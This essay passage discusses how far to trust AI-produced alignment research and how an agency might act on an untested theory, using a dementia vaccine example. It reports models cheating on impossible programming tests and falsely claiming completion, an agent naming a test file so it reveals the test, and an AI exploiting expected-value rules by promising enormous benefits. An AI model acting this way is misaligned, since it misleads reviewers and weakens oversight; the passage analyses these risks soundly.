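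A tester could use the second experiment to decide how far to trust reviews of a conceptual claim. If reviewers find 30 per cent of planted mistakes, their approval means much less than if they find 95 per cent. But reviewers who are good at finding mistakes planted by a human may still miss the kind that an AI system makes.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute raise this worry in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that research done by AI could lead people to believe that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no system is sabotaging the work. The risk comes from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a laboratory experiment implies about how a system will behave in the outside world.

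Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers might miss more errors in research by AI than in research by humans. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test to the model being tested. The volume of research by AI leaves reviewers less time for each paper, and some arguments may be too unfamiliar for any human to follow.

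Even when individual studies are right, people can combine them badly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. It passes ten tests, each of which a safe system always passes and a dangerous one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, the probability of danger falls to about 0.01 per cent. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption about how such systems behave. If there is a 20 per cent chance that this assumption is wrong, and a dangerous system would then pass every test, the probability falls only to about 2 per cent, some 200 times higher than if the tests were independent.

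So far this is mainly an argument about what could happen. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks as evidence that current models already make serious errors. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 per cent of the time. But researchers caught those errors, so the figures don't measure how many others go unnoticed.

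Their argument does weaken Carlsmith's boundary between testable and conceptual research. Even when an experiment gives a clear result, people may have to judge what it means for the question they care about. Carlsmith partly agrees, since he regards combining evidence into a case for safety as conceptual work. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose a bad judgement, but Bowkis and colleagues fear that people may discover a mistake about a powerful AI system only after releasing the system, when it is too late to correct the mistake.

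### What to do with an untested theory

The health agency in the dementia example has to decide about the vaccine this year, whatever it thinks of the theory. It has four main options and can combine some of them.

#### Use the theory to choose experiments

Philosophers distinguish between accepting a theory and pursuing it, a distinction that *Rationally warranted promise* traces to Larry Laudan. A theory can be worth investigating even if it is probably false, because the investigation may require few resources or the answer may be valuable. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid says that physicists now often defend work on string theory this way, without claiming that the theory is likely to be right.

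The agency could order enough vaccine for a third of the children and choose which children get it by lot. This would keep the factory open and give researchers the comparison they need. If the theory predicts that an early sign of the dementia appears in the blood by age 25, researchers would have a first result long before the children grow old. This is probably the best choice when a small step is affordable and leaves the larger decision open. It doesn't help an agency that must choose between treating everyone and treating nobody.

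#### Rely only on what has passed a test

Suppose a short trial shows that the vaccine reduces a protein associated with dementia. The agency could rely on that result without believing that the virus causes the disease. The result may still hold if the theory that led to it is abandoned, as Fresnel's mathematics did after physicists gave up the ether. But if the agency needs to know whether the vaccine prevents dementia, the trial hasn't tested that. Once people start using the protein as a measure of success, they may also forget that reducing it is different from preventing dementia.

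#### Give the theory a graded level of trust

The agency could estimate the theory's probability and compare the likely costs and benefits. Suppose vaccinating all the children costs 1 unit, including side effects, and would prevent harm worth 20 units if the theory is true. With probability p, the average gain is

20p − 1

so the programme is worthwhile if p is above 5 per cent. An agency that puts the theory at 10 per cent expects to gain 1 unit, while one that puts it at 2 per cent expects to lose 0.6. This approach is attractive when waiting could do great harm, because the agency doesn't have to believe the theory in order to act on it.

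But the decision may then depend on a figure that is little more than a guess. If estimates range from 1 to 10 per cent, the calculation doesn't show which choice is better. It is more useful when the possible gain is so large, or the possible loss so small, that every reasonable estimate leads to the same choice.

An AI system could also exploit this rule by promising enormous benefits. If the vaccine would prevent harm worth 2,000 units, a probability of 0.05 per cent would justify it, and nobody can reliably distinguish that from zero. The agency should therefore estimate the benefit independently. It should also consider rival theories together, because an assessor who looks at fifty mutually exclusive theories one at a time may give each a probability of 5 per cent, which adds up to 250 per cent when the total cannot exceed 100.

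#### Decline to use it

The agency could also make its decision as if nobody had proposed the theory. This is sensible when acting on a false theory would do irreversible damage, or when the developer has withheld logs or failed predictions. It is also the safest response to a conceptual argument that no independent reviewer can follow. Developers would have another reason to look for testable consequences if they knew that a persuasive but untested theory would not be enough.

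Declining could still harm the children. If the theory is true and the factory closes, some of them will develop a dementia that the agency could have prevented. The existing policy may also rest on untested assumptions, perhaps including that the virus is harmless in the long run. Before keeping that policy, the agency should ask which risky predictions based on those assumptions have been tested and held up.
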